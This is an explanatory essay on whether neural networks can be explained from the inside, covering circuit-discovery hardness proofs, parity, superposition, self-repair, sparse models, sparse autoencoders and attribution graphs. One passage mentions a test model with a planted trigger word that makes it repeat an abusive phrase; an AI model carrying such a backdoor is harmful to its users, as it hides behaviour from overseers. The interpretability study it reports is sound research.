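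Smooth functions, whose output can't jump when the input changes slightly, are a more realistic case. Such a function can be described by dividing the inputs into small cells and storing one value for each. With cells one degree wide and thermometers that read from 0 to 40, this takes 40 values for one thermometer, 64,000 for three and about 10^16 for ten. Rao uses a grid like this to prove an upper limit on explanation complexity that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The limit shows that a grid is enough, but a shorter description may exist. Rao also gives a lower limit that is supposed to hold for every smooth function, but some simple functions violate it. For example, an output that rises by one unit for each degree in the living room is smooth, and its formula fits on one line however many other thermometers there are.

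Explanations can be much simpler if they only have to cover a limited region. Rao proves that the best explanation of a region is never worse than the best explanation of the same length for the whole model. Rao also claims that the length needed grows only with the logarithm of the region's size. The proof of this second claim holds only when the region is so small that one constant value is accurate enough throughout it. Rao divides larger regions into pieces and has a program look up the value for each one, but doesn't count the bits needed to store those values.

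A single number that is right only very close to one input isn't much of an explanation. A simple explanation is useful when it holds across a region of inputs where part of the network has no effect. For example, the thermostat box's frost unit outputs zero in mild weather, so "light below 19 degrees" may be exact then, even though it fails in January. How often a large network has such regions depends on the network, and Rao's theorems don't cover it.

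### Which parts does the network need?

A short explanation might exist but be impossible to find. Much research on networks starts by looking for a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that carries out a particular task, and finding one can be difficult.

Suppose a landing light with a switch at each end of the stairs should be on when exactly one switch is up. Four units can control it if a switch counts as 1 when up and 0 when down. Unit 1 adds the two switches. Unit 2 adds them and subtracts one, unit 3 subtracts the second switch from the first, and unit 4 subtracts the first from the second. Units 2, 3 and 4 pass on zero instead of a negative number. The output is unit 1, minus twice unit 2, plus units 3 and 4, and the light comes on if the output is above zero.

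| Switches up | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If someone disables unit 2, the light wrongly stays on when both switches are up, so unit 2 looks essential. But if they disable units 1 and 2 together, the light works correctly. So testing the units one at a time doesn't show which ones the network could do without. The sure way to find out is to try all sixteen combinations, six of which run the light correctly. A network with 302 units, the number of neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, has about 10^91 combinations.

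A problem with many possible combinations isn't necessarily hard. Navigation software finds the shortest route without trying every route. To show that finding circuits is hard, Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, imagined a neuroscientist who has an animal's complete wiring diagram and can silence or stimulate any neurons while watching all the others. The neuroscientist wants to find, for example, the smallest set of neurons that is enough to produce a certain behaviour, or the neurons that every such set must include.

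Ramaswamy proved that a fast general method for any of six questions of this kind would also solve the clique problem. In that problem, you get a list of who knows whom and have to determine whether it contains, say, 20 people who all know each other. The proof turns the list into a nervous system with a sensory neuron, a motor neuron and one neuron for each person. The neurons of people who know each other are connected. A signal from the sensory neuron makes every person's neuron fire once. A person's neuron fires a second time only if the neurons of at least 19 acquaintances fired the first time. The motor neuron responds if all the people's neurons fire together, or if the same 20 fire together twice. If the neuroscientist silences all but 20 of the people's neurons, the motor neuron still responds only if those 20 people all know each other. Finding a working circuit of 22 neurons is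 therefore the same task as finding 20 such people.

Nobody has found a fast method for the clique problem, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Such a method exists only if P equals NP, meaning that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most computer scientists expect that P does not equal NP, but the question is open.

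Ramaswamy also compared the number of possible experiments with the length of a life. An 80-year life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, and a person has somewhere near 100 billion neurons. At one experiment a second, there wouldn't be time to test each neuron even once.

The limit in the proof applies to the total work, both the neuroscientist's reasoning and the experiments. Someone who knew the wiring diagram of one of Ramaswamy's circuits and how its neurons respond could look for the 20 acquaintances on paper, without experimenting on the animal. So the result is better described as a barrier to computation than as a minimum number of experiments. It is therefore relevant to artificial networks too, even though experiments on them are easy to run.

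In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham extended the analysis to artificial networks made of layers of simple units, which language models also contain. They proved that finding a circuit below a given size that gives the same output as the whole network is hard, even for a single input. Finding one guaranteed to be close to the smallest is also hard. The same is true of finding a small group of units whose removal changes the output, or a small group that would make the network behave as if it had received a different input.

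The search is even harder if the circuit must match the network on every input. Researchers can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it once, but checking it on every input may be infeasible. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on the researchers' test inputs but fails on others.

Some questions about networks are easy to answer. There is a fast way to find units that respond strongly to every example of a concept and weakly to every example of something else. There is also a practical way to check whether a network can work without any of the units in a particular group, as long as the group is small.

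One of Adolfi and colleagues' hard problems involves only inputs and outputs. The task is to find the smallest set of input values that would settle a given decision whatever the other inputs were. On a cold night, for example, the living-room reading alone might guarantee that the thermostat box will light the boiler. Finding such sets is hard even for a network with one hidden layer (a single layer of units between input and output). Someone who studies only a network's behaviour can therefore meet the same obstacle.

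### What depended on the refuted hypothesis

Ramaswamy wrote that the six questions need exponentially many experiments unless P equals NP, but the proof doesn't show this. Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh point out in a survey that proofs of this type show only that no fast method exists if P and NP differ. They leave open how slow the best method must be. It might take *n* to the power log *n* steps, for example, which is about 10^20 for 302 neurons. That is far too many for a worm that lives a few weeks, but much less than 10^91.

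Computer scientists used to fill this gap with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. Hundreds of papers relied on it, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it by finding a faster algorithm. The algorithm's running time grows roughly like exp(*n*/√log *n*), as Aaronson (2026) noted on his blog in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*.

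The new algorithm removes the support for the word "exponentially". A programmer can also rewrite a clique problem as a logic puzzle whose number of variables grows in proportion to the number of people, so the algorithm solves the clique problem, and finds the smallest circuits in Ramaswamy's constructed nervous systems, in less than exponential time. In practice this is little help, because the formula still gives about 10^55 steps for a puzzle with 302 variables. The refutation doesn't affect Adolfi and colleagues' main results, which assume only that P and NP differ, because the new algorithm is far too slow to show that P equals NP.

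Their finding that shallow networks and small circuits don't make the search easy is less secure, because it depends on a separate conjecture. For the clique problem, this conjecture means that looking for even a small group of mutual acquaintances becomes impractical as the list of people grows. Chen, Eickmeyer and Flum note in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Parameterized Clique Problem* that the Exponential Time Hypothesis implies the conjecture in this case. Researchers have now lost that reason to believe it, although nobody has refuted the conjecture itself.

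### Undecidable and irreducible

Some arguments against explanation rest on more general results about computer programs. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behaviour and then does the opposite. Henry Rice later extended this result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. Proponents argue that if a large network is a program, nobody can have a general method for working out what it will do.

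But a language model takes a fixed number of steps to produce each token, and its prompts have a maximum length. In principle, anyone could answer any question about its next token by trying every prompt, though there are far too many in practice. Turing's result applies only if the model can keep unlimited notes and go on working indefinitely. Even then, it rules out only a single method that works for every program, and programmers often prove that a particular program does what it should. Rice's theorem is about input-output behaviour, not facts about a program's text, such as whether it contains a certain instruction, which are easy to establish. So the theorem is, if anything, a greater problem for people who want to describe only behaviour than for people who want to explain how the program produces it.

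A process that Wolfram calls computationally irreducible can still have a short explanation, if he is right that nobody can predict some of his patterns of black and white cells without growing them. When each cell's colour depends on the three cells above it, those three have only eight possible arrangements, so eight bits are enough to state the rule completely. This rule is a one-line mechanistic explanation of the pattern.

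Irreducibility does limit prediction. Someone who knows the eight-bit rule still can't tell what the millionth row looks like without running the rule. A language model produces its next token in a fraction of a second, so nobody needs a shortcut to predict that. But even a full understanding of an agent's mechanism might not be enough to predict what it will do after a month of work.

### Networks built to be difficult

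The hardness proofs share a weakness. To show that a question is hard, Ramaswamy, and Adolfi and colleagues, design networks that contain a clique problem. This proves that no fast method works on all networks, but training might never produce the difficult ones. Particular networks can still be explained, as when Nanda and colleagues found the clocks in their addition networks.

Ramaswamy considered this objection and replied that the difficult circuits are simple ones that turn a stimulus into a response, so circuits that do more complicated things are probably at least as hard to understand. This isn't a proof, and training may favour orderly solutions even to complicated tasks. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because current methods often give conflicting circuits or circuits that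 don't behave like the network. Those results are a reason for concern, although poor methods would produce them even on networks that are easy to explain. The theorems can't settle whether trained networks have a helpful structure, because they don't cover training.

Both papers propose an easier goal, which is to find a quasi-minimal circuit. This is a set of parts that is enough to produce the behaviour and includes at least one part known to be necessary to the set, though others may be superfluous. An experimenter can find one by repeated halving. They line up the neurons and silence the first half. If the behaviour survives, they also silence half of the remainder, and if it fails, they restore half of those they silenced. They continue until silencing one more neuron would stop the behaviour. Ramaswamy estimates that this would take only about 40 experiments in a brain with 100 billion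 neurons.

This is much less informative than the smallest circuit, because it could include nearly the whole brain. Adolfi and colleagues think that automated circuit-finding tools mostly solve this easier problem. One such tool, published by Conmy and colleagues in 2023, tries removing a network's components one at a time and leaves out each one whose removal makes little difference. Adolfi and colleagues think that solving the easier problem explains why such tools sometimes give interesting results, and why the circuits vary so much with the settings and often contain unnecessary parts.

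### Too many explanations

If a researcher removes units from the landing-light network one at a time, the result depends on the order. Starting with unit 1, the researcher can delete units 1 and 2 but must then keep 3 and 4, and would conclude that the network checks whether either switch is up without the other. Starting with unit 4, the researcher deletes units 4 and 3 and keeps 2 and 1, and would conclude that the network counts the switches that are up and cancels the result if there are two. Each circuit runs the light perfectly and needs both of its units, but the two circuits have no units in common.

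Each researcher has correctly described only half of the network, which does both calculations and adds the results. A circuit can be sufficient for a behaviour without being everything that produces it. Ramaswamy expects animals to have many such alternative circuits for each behaviour, and Adolfi and colleagues proved that even counting them is hard.

One circuit can also have several interpretations. Unit 1 could stand for "how many switches are up" or "is any switch up". Both interpretations predict the light correctly, and they differ only when both switches are up. The unit's value is then 2, as the first interpretation predicts, whereas the second predicts the same value as for one switch. A researcher who records only whether the unit is active can't tell them apart. This illustrates Ayonrinde and Jaburi's point that interpretations hold only at a given precision.

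The problem becomes severe when researchers work in the other direction, starting with a proposed algorithm and looking for a translation between its steps and the network's activations. Suppose a network only copies the positions of the two switches into two units. Someone claims that it works out whether exactly one switch is up, and offers a codebook that lists the answer for each pair of values. The codebook is always right, but the answers come from the person who wrote it, not from the network. With a large enough codebook, anyone could match the steps of almost any algorithm to the activations of any network that keeps its inputs distinguishable.

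A successful match is therefore no evidence about the network if there is no limit on the translation. Researchers can allow only simple translations, such as weighted sums of activations, but this assumes that networks represent things in that simple way. They can also count the codebook as part of the explanation's length. The claim about the copying network would then be no shorter than a table of the light's behaviour, while the explanations of the four-unit network would need hardly any codebook.

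Stricter tests also reduce the number of candidates. A circuit that agrees with the network on a hundred test inputs may disagree on the next one, whereas a proof can show that the two agree across a whole range of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is a recent attempt to combine such proofs with automated search for circuits.

The thermostat box shows how a proof of this kind can work. Suppose the first unit passes on the number of degrees by which the living room is below 19, and the fifth unit adds this to the contributions of the other three. If the living room is between 15 and 17 degrees, the first unit passes on a number between 2 and 4. If the other three units together can't contribute less than −1, the total is at least 1. That is above zero, so the boiler lights with or without the other three units. This proves that the first unit is a sufficient circuit for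 the whole range, including temperatures that nobody has tested.

The hardness results don't rule out proofs like this, because a method can still succeed on many networks and run out of time on others. Gross and colleagues met a more serious difficulty with rounding errors. The proof has to allow for the worst case at each step, so the possible range of the total widens with every layer, and in a large network it may soon include both answers. A guarantee for a narrow range of inputs is easier to get, but it covers fewer of the cases people worry about. It also doesn't show that the circuit is unique, since both halves of the landing-light network would pass a test on every possible input.

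## Are neural networks holistic?

The hardness proofs don't settle what trained networks are like. Experiments can help, but their results are easy to misread because "holistic" can mean two things. It can mean that every part matters, so that a change anywhere may change the output, or that the system has no short description. The third step of the five-step argument infers the second from the first. Fermentation was one counterexample, and a staircase light is a clearer one.

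### Twenty switches and one light

Suppose a staircase in a tall building has twenty switches for one light, which is on when an odd number of switches are up and off otherwise. Mathematicians call this rule parity, and the landing light with two switches followed the same rule. The twenty switches have 1,048,576 possible settings, and in every one of them, flipping any switch changes the light.

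A caretaker who looks for a correlation between the light and any one switch will find none. The light is on in exactly half of the settings with the third switch up and in exactly half of those with it down, and the same is true of every other switch. Even a caretaker who knows the positions of nineteen of the twenty switches can guess whether the light is on no better than by tossing a coin.

Electricians nevertheless wire staircase lights this way. Two wires run between the first switch and the last, and only one of them is live. Each switch in between either lets the wires run straight on or crosses them over, and the last switch connects the bulb to one of the two. So the mechanism has only two states, depending on which wire is live, and each switch either changes the state or leaves it alone. In code the rule is `sum(x)%2`, which is eight characters, or 64 bits. A table showing whether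 the bulb is on for every combination of settings takes more than a million bits.

A neural network can do the same job with twenty units. Each unit counts the switches that are up, subtracts a fixed number (0 for the first unit, 1 for the second, and so on up to 19), and passes on the result, or zero if the result is negative. The network's output is the first unit's value, minus twice the second's, plus twice the third's, and so on with alternating signs. When fifteen switches are up, fifteen units are active, each depends on every switch, and the output depends on all fifteen units. The parts are thoroughly entangled, yet the second and third sentences of this paragraph describe them exactly.

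Two other rules are useful for comparison. In the first, there are twenty-one switches and the light is on when most of them are on. Flipping a switch then changes the light only when the other twenty are evenly split. In the second, there are twenty switches, and a coin toss for each combination of switch positions decides whether the light is on.

| Rule | How often one flip changes the light | Correct guesses from one switch | Length of description |
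|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 20 switches | Always | 50% | 64 bits |
| Majority of 21 switches | 18% of settings | 59% | 72 bits |
| Coin toss for each setting of 20 | About half of settings | About 50% | About a million bits |

Parity and the coin tosses look almost the same if you list only their correlations, although one description is 16,000 times longer than the other. A system whose parts hardly interact can also need a long description, as a telephone directory does. So how much a system's parts depend on one another is a poor guide to how short its description can be.

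### Estimating the answer from a sample

Some networks can't compute anything like parity on long inputs. Szegedy (2026), in *Holographic Functions and Neural Networks*, considers functions that turn a string of bits into a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a picture shows a cat. He calls a function holographic if someone can estimate its value, with high probability and small error, from a limited number of randomly chosen bits, with the same limit for strings of any length.

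A function that varies smoothly with the average of the bits is holographic, because a small random sample estimates the average well however many bits there are, just as a poll of a thousand people works about as well for a country as for a city. Exact majority is not holographic, because you can't tell from a small sample who won a nearly tied vote. Parity fails much more clearly, because a sample that misses even one bit is useless for determining it.

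Szegedy proved that the holographic functions are the ones that a certain kind of bounded network can approximate, if the limits may change somewhat. The network can have any number of inputs, but the number of other units and the total weight entering each of them are limited. A small change in a unit's total input can't make its output jump. When the network's input is long, most individual bits can have only a small influence on the result.

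This is a reason to expect that a network needs many more units or weights to compute parity as the input grows. It doesn't show that large language models don't compute parity. Twenty units were enough for twenty switches, and a language model has far more units than that. Szegedy's theorem is also about how the output depends on the inputs, whereas the five-step argument is about how the output depends on the parts in between.

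### Two units, three topics

People who study the parts between stimulus and response usually start with single units, and often find that one unit responds to several unrelated things. This can happen in two quite different ways.

Suppose a network has two units to record whether a text is about cooking or tennis. It could use one unit for each topic, but training might just as well produce one that records cooking plus tennis and another that records cooking minus tennis. Neuroscientists call this kind of response to mixtures mixed selectivity. Here, a change of coordinates separates the topics, since half the sum of the two units gives cooking and half the difference gives tennis.

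The same two units can also represent a third topic, tax. Their activations can be read as a position on a map, with the first unit giving the distance east and the second the distance north. Each topic moves the position one step in its own direction, and the three directions are 120 degrees apart. A later unit can detect each topic by measuring how far the position has moved in that topic's direction, counting negative distances as zero. A text about cooking alone scores 1 for cooking and 0 for the other two topics. A text about cooking and tennis scores a half for each and 0 for tax. If a text covers all three topics, the steps cancel and every score is 0.

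This arrangement, called superposition, lets a network store more features than it has units, provided that few features are active at once. If cooking points east, the first unit responds to all three topics, and no change of coordinates can give each topic its own unit because there are only two units. Mixed selectivity alone is therefore only an inconvenience to someone explaining a network, while superposition introduces errors that an account that treats features as separate will miss.

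### Separating tasks that share every unit

As a strict test of whether two abilities depend on separate parts of the brain, neurologists look for a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs the first ability and spares the second, while a different injury does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) applied this test to artificial networks in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*.

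The researchers trained networks of 256 units on eleven tasks at once. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to report the stronger of two stimuli. They then looked for ways to divide the activations into a part for each of these two tasks and a remainder. They tried assigning whole units to each part, rotating the coordinates before dividing them, and dividing them after a general linear map, which can also stretch and skew them. They then set one part to zero at every step while the network attempted 500 new trials of each task.

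Their score is the smaller of the two intended losses in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones, with a minimum of zero. For example, if removing the first part lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on its own task and 5 on the other, and removing the second part lowers it by 50 on its own task and 10 on the other, the score is 0.50 minus 0.10, or 0.40.

| How the activations are divided | Score in tanh networks | Score in softplus networks |
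|---|---|---|
| By unit | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| After a rotation | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| After a general linear map | 0.47 | 0.70 |

The two kinds of network differ in what a unit does with its total. A tanh unit squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, and a softplus unit uses a smoothed version of the thermostat box's rule of passing on the total or zero. Both kinds of network did the same tasks, so the tasks didn't require the overlap between units in the tanh networks, which came from how the units work.

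A sufficiently flexible map might create a separation that the network doesn't have. Saha and colleagues tested for this with pairs of tasks that should share a computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them, and no setting they tried scored above about 0.05. They also trained ten networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. Maps fitted to the task scored 0.26 on average, against 0.01 for maps fitted to shuffled answers and 0.001 for random maps with the same amount of stretching. The controls are convincing, but the networks are small and the scores in the table come from a single pair of tasks.

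The motion and colour networks also show how a correlation inside a network can mislead. The researchers found the single direction along which activity best predicted the motion signal, and it accounted for 77% of the variation. Removing that direction changed the accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The network evidently carried the information in other directions too.

This weakens the study's other results, on pretrained vision and language models. The researchers separated the content of a picture from its artistic style, and the grammar of a sentence from its meaning, but they tested the parts by retrieval. For style, they found an image's nearest neighbours according to the style part alone and counted how many had the same style. In one vision model, neighbours in the style part shared the image's style sixteen times as often as neighbours in the content part did. This shows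 where the information is, but not that removing the style part would make the model lose its ability to distinguish styles and nothing else.

The claim that a network consists of two parts and a remainder is short, but specifying where the parts are may take a long description, even when they separate cleanly. A general linear map on 256 units has 65,536 numbers, as many as there are weights connecting the units to one another. In the motion and colour networks, fifteen dimensions were enough for each part, and specifying one such part takes about 7,700 numbers.

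### When features interfere

Separate parts are only useful to an explanation if their effects roughly add up. Suppose one feature, meaning a pattern of activations that stands for something, adds 3 to a unit's total, and another subtracts 2. The unit outputs its total, or zero if the total is negative. Alone, the first feature produces an output of 3 and the second an output of 0, so if their effects added up, the pair would produce 3. Together they produce 1, because the second feature's effect on the output depends on whether the first is present.

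*Interactions between crosscoder features* measures how much of this happens in a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A crosscoder is similar, but it uses one dictionary for many layers at once. The dictionary in this paper had 1,536 features.

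On average, the strongest feature at a unit supplied only 30% of the total size of the features' contributions. The researchers then trained new crosscoders with a penalty for spreading contributions over several features. The share rose to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the activations, and to 92% with a quarter more error. The language model didn't change, so much of the apparent interdependence came from the choice of dictionary.

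The concentrated features also contributed more to performance. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each unit in the second layer, one of the new crosscoders preserved 63% of the performance that the full set of features recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. In a separate check that used a language model as judge, the new features were about as easy to describe in words as the old ones.

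The results were much worse in later layers, even with every feature kept. On a scale where 1 means the model performs as usual and 0 means it performs as if the layer were switched off, the score fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. The dictionary loses most of what the last layer does, so it can't support a strong claim about how simple that layer is. The method's guarantees are also meaningful only for single layers of units, not for the whole model.

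Interactions can also be informative. In a version of the model with a planted trigger word that makes it repeat an abusive phrase, the trigger interacted more strongly with other features than most words did, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of it.

### Backups and counterweights

Hendrycks and Hiscott observed that language models often keep working after being damaged. One reason is self-repair, in which other parts of the model make up for what is missing.

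Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, examined how GPT-2 small supplies the name "Mary" after reading that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave a drink to somebody. The model has 144 attention heads, each of which weighs the earlier words in its own way, and three of them are mainly responsible for supplying the name. Removing all three lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by about a tenth, from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as one would expect from removing them separately.

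Anyone who disables heads one at a time will underestimate both the main heads and their backups, because the backups take over when a main head is disabled and appear idle while the main heads are working. Gong and colleagues proved that certain measurements of the undamaged model, including the effect of disabling one part alone, can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from a useless part.

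Their remedy is to measure each head's effect twice, first with the three main heads present and then with them removed, and look for heads whose effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranking heads by this growth picked out the eight known backups with a score of 0.94, while the best method that used only the undamaged model scored 0.67. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads, whose loss did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40. The backups therefore belong to this particular circuit and aren't a general response to damage. Describing a backup's contribution requires mentioning other heads, but the description can still be as short as saying that the backup matters when these three heads fail.

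Another account of self-repair needs no parts that switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two units carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied the strength of this core signal in steps, from its normal value (λ = 1) through no signal (λ = 0) to a complete reversal (λ = −1), and measured how much other units later in the model contributed to the right answer. For most of them, the contribution followed a straight line:

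contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes without the core signal, and γ is a fixed number for that unit. Take a unit with own = 0.5 and γ = −2. In the undamaged model it contributes −1.5, which counts against the correct verdict. Deleting the core signal raises its contribution to 0.5. This is only because the unit no longer opposes the core signal, though it can look as if the unit is compensating for the damage. Ahmad and colleagues call such a unit a counterweight.

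Of the 81 units and similar directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The researchers fitted each line to three signal strengths and tested it at two others inside the same range. The typical error was 9% of the range of the unit's response. This is a good example of strong interdependence that can be described briefly, with two or three numbers per unit. The proportions may not hold for other units, because the researchers chose these for having vocabulary about truth in their outputs. The straight lines also fail when someone pushes the signal well past a reversal.

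The two accounts may both be right about different parts of a model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes what happens to the model Pythia-410M as researchers remove ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text. Some of the remaining heads normally suppress copying, and this suppression almost disappears by the tenth removal, as the counterweight account predicts. But other heads act as backups. They barely respond when researchers cut only the direct connection from the damaged heads, so their response to the removals must depend on some less direct route.

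### Training networks to come apart

If networks are tangled partly because of how people train them, training them differently might make them clearer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each unit can then read from only a few others, which makes it harder to spread one concept over many units.

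They compared the sparse models with ordinary dense ones on twenty small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they disabled as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance at a fixed level. The remaining circuits were about sixteen times smaller in the sparse models than in dense models that predicted code equally well. The sparse model's circuit for closing a quotation in Python has nine connections. One unit detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type of mark to the place where the string ends.

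Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and closes the list with two brackets if the average is high enough. This average falls as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would wrongly close a long nested list with one bracket. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. Short test cases would not have revealed this weakness.

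Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most advanced models. Gao and colleagues picked tasks that looked simple, yet interpreting each of three circuits took about a day of a researcher's time. They accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Their result shows that some tangled circuits are avoidable on easy tasks, but it doesn't refute Lillicrap and Kording's argument about hard ones.

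Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested the sparse models one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". They then checked each rule on text not used to write it. The rule held up for about 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model, 9.6% in a second sparse model, and 1.5% in a dense model with the same design.

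Most of the surviving weights in the sparse models still had no such rule. Without a check on new text, many weights would also have seemed to have rules when they didn't. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model, 12% of weights seemed to have a good rule on the text that the rules came from, but only 0.4% passed the strictest test.

### Taking the weights apart after training

Parameter decomposition aims to do something similar for an existing model by expressing its weights as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one pattern of activations and writes another. The goal is for only a few pieces to matter for any given input. Two versions from 2025 worked mainly on toy models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a third version to a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights.

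Their method has to avoid producing something like Block's list of conversations. Someone could invent a separate piece for every training example, each built to give the right output for that example alone. Only one piece would be needed at a time, and the result would be a table of inputs and outputs that revealed nothing about the model. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that removing the unneeded pieces, in any combination and by any amount, leaves the output unchanged. The invented pieces fail this test because they interfere with one another as soon as several are present. During training, a search procedure looks for the combination of removals that changes the output most.

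The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, and an average of 205 of them, or 2%, were needed at each position in a text. Many had recognisable roles, and some spanned several attention heads, which suggests that a head isn't always the natural unit of explanation. The researchers changed how the model predicts emoticons by rewriting a single piece.

Given the sizes of the layers, each piece takes between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers to write down, so 205 of them take at most about 800,000, or 3% of the 28 million weights that the researchers decomposed. But all 10,000 pieces together take between 15 million and 38 million numbers, about as many as the weights. The decomposition therefore gives a much shorter account of what the model does at one point in a text, but hardly shortens the account of the whole model. It could still make the whole model easier to summarise if short verbal descriptions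 can replace many of the pieces.

Those short accounts are also only approximate. With just the needed pieces, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8 to 12% of its training. A brief search for harmful combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces finds some that change the predictions moderately, but a search sixteen times longer finds some that make them unrecognisable. Bushnaq and colleagues think a perfect score would be the wrong goal, because a thorough search can always exploit small random effects in parts that hardly matter. They don't know how much robustness is enough.

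Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, used a related method on Qwen-3-8B, which is more than a hundred times larger. They tie each piece of the weights to the activation features it reads or writes. Many different sets of pieces add up to the same weights, so researchers need some constraint like this to choose among them.

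## How much of a language model has been explained from the inside?

Parameter decomposition splits up a model's weights. Most researchers who study large language models split up the activations instead, and they have done this with a commercial model. Their work is the best test so far of whether anyone can briefly explain how such a system works inside. It has produced detailed explanations of individual answers, though the researchers report that it fails more often than it succeeds.

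### From activations to features

Because of superposition, nobody can find a model's features by reading its units one at a time, so researchers try to recover them with sparse autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained several on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Each token has 2,304 activations in each layer they studied, and each autoencoder had a dictionary of 73,728 possible features.

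An autoencoder of this kind has two stages. Its encoder computes a strength for each feature, which is a weighted sum of the 2,304 activations plus a constant, and sets low strengths to zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations. Every feature has a direction, meaning its own list of 2,304 numbers, and the decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results. In the simplest version, training adjusts both stages to make this total as small as possible:

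squared error in the rebuilt activations + λ × sum of the feature strengths

The second term penalizes the autoencoder for using many features at once, and a larger λ strengthens the penalty. In the versions that Korznikov and colleagues trained, between 80 and 320 of the 73,728 features were active at a typical token.

The two units that represented cooking, tennis and tax show how this can go wrong. Suppose an autoencoder has three features, one in the direction of each topic. For a text about cooking, it rebuilds the activations exactly. For a text about cooking and tennis, the cooking and tennis features each have a strength of only a half, so the rebuilt activations are half as large as the real ones.

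Training produces features without names. To name one, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what those texts have in common. Korznikov and colleagues automated this by giving a language model up to 15 such texts and asking for a short description. A second model was then tested on whether it could use the description to separate 50 texts that activate the feature from 50 that don't. The description therefore gives only an input-output law for one part of the model being studied, and a mechanistic explanation also has to describe how the parts connect.

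### From Dallas to Austin

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing such connections, described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that stronger models have since overtaken.

A transformer alternates between attention, which moves information from one token to another, and ordinary layers of units, which process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the ordinary layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It reads the activations entering a layer and predicts the outputs of that layer and all later ones, using a small number of features at a time. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features in total.

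To explain one answer, the researchers run the original model on the prompt and fix the attention at its values from that run. They add an error term wherever the features fail to match the original activations. Each feature's input is then the sum of contributions from earlier features, error terms and the tokens of the prompt. If one feature has a strength of 2 and its connection to another is 1.5, it contributes 3. The researchers draw these contributions as an attribution graph, a network of arrows that leads from the prompt to the answer. They can remove about nine-tenths of the features and lose about a fifth of the behaviour explained. The remaining graph may still have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows, so they group features with similar meanings by hand.

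Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or memorised a similar sentence. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital, and these, together with the Texas features, activate features that promote "Austin".

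The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capital of a different state. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital. Finally, they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

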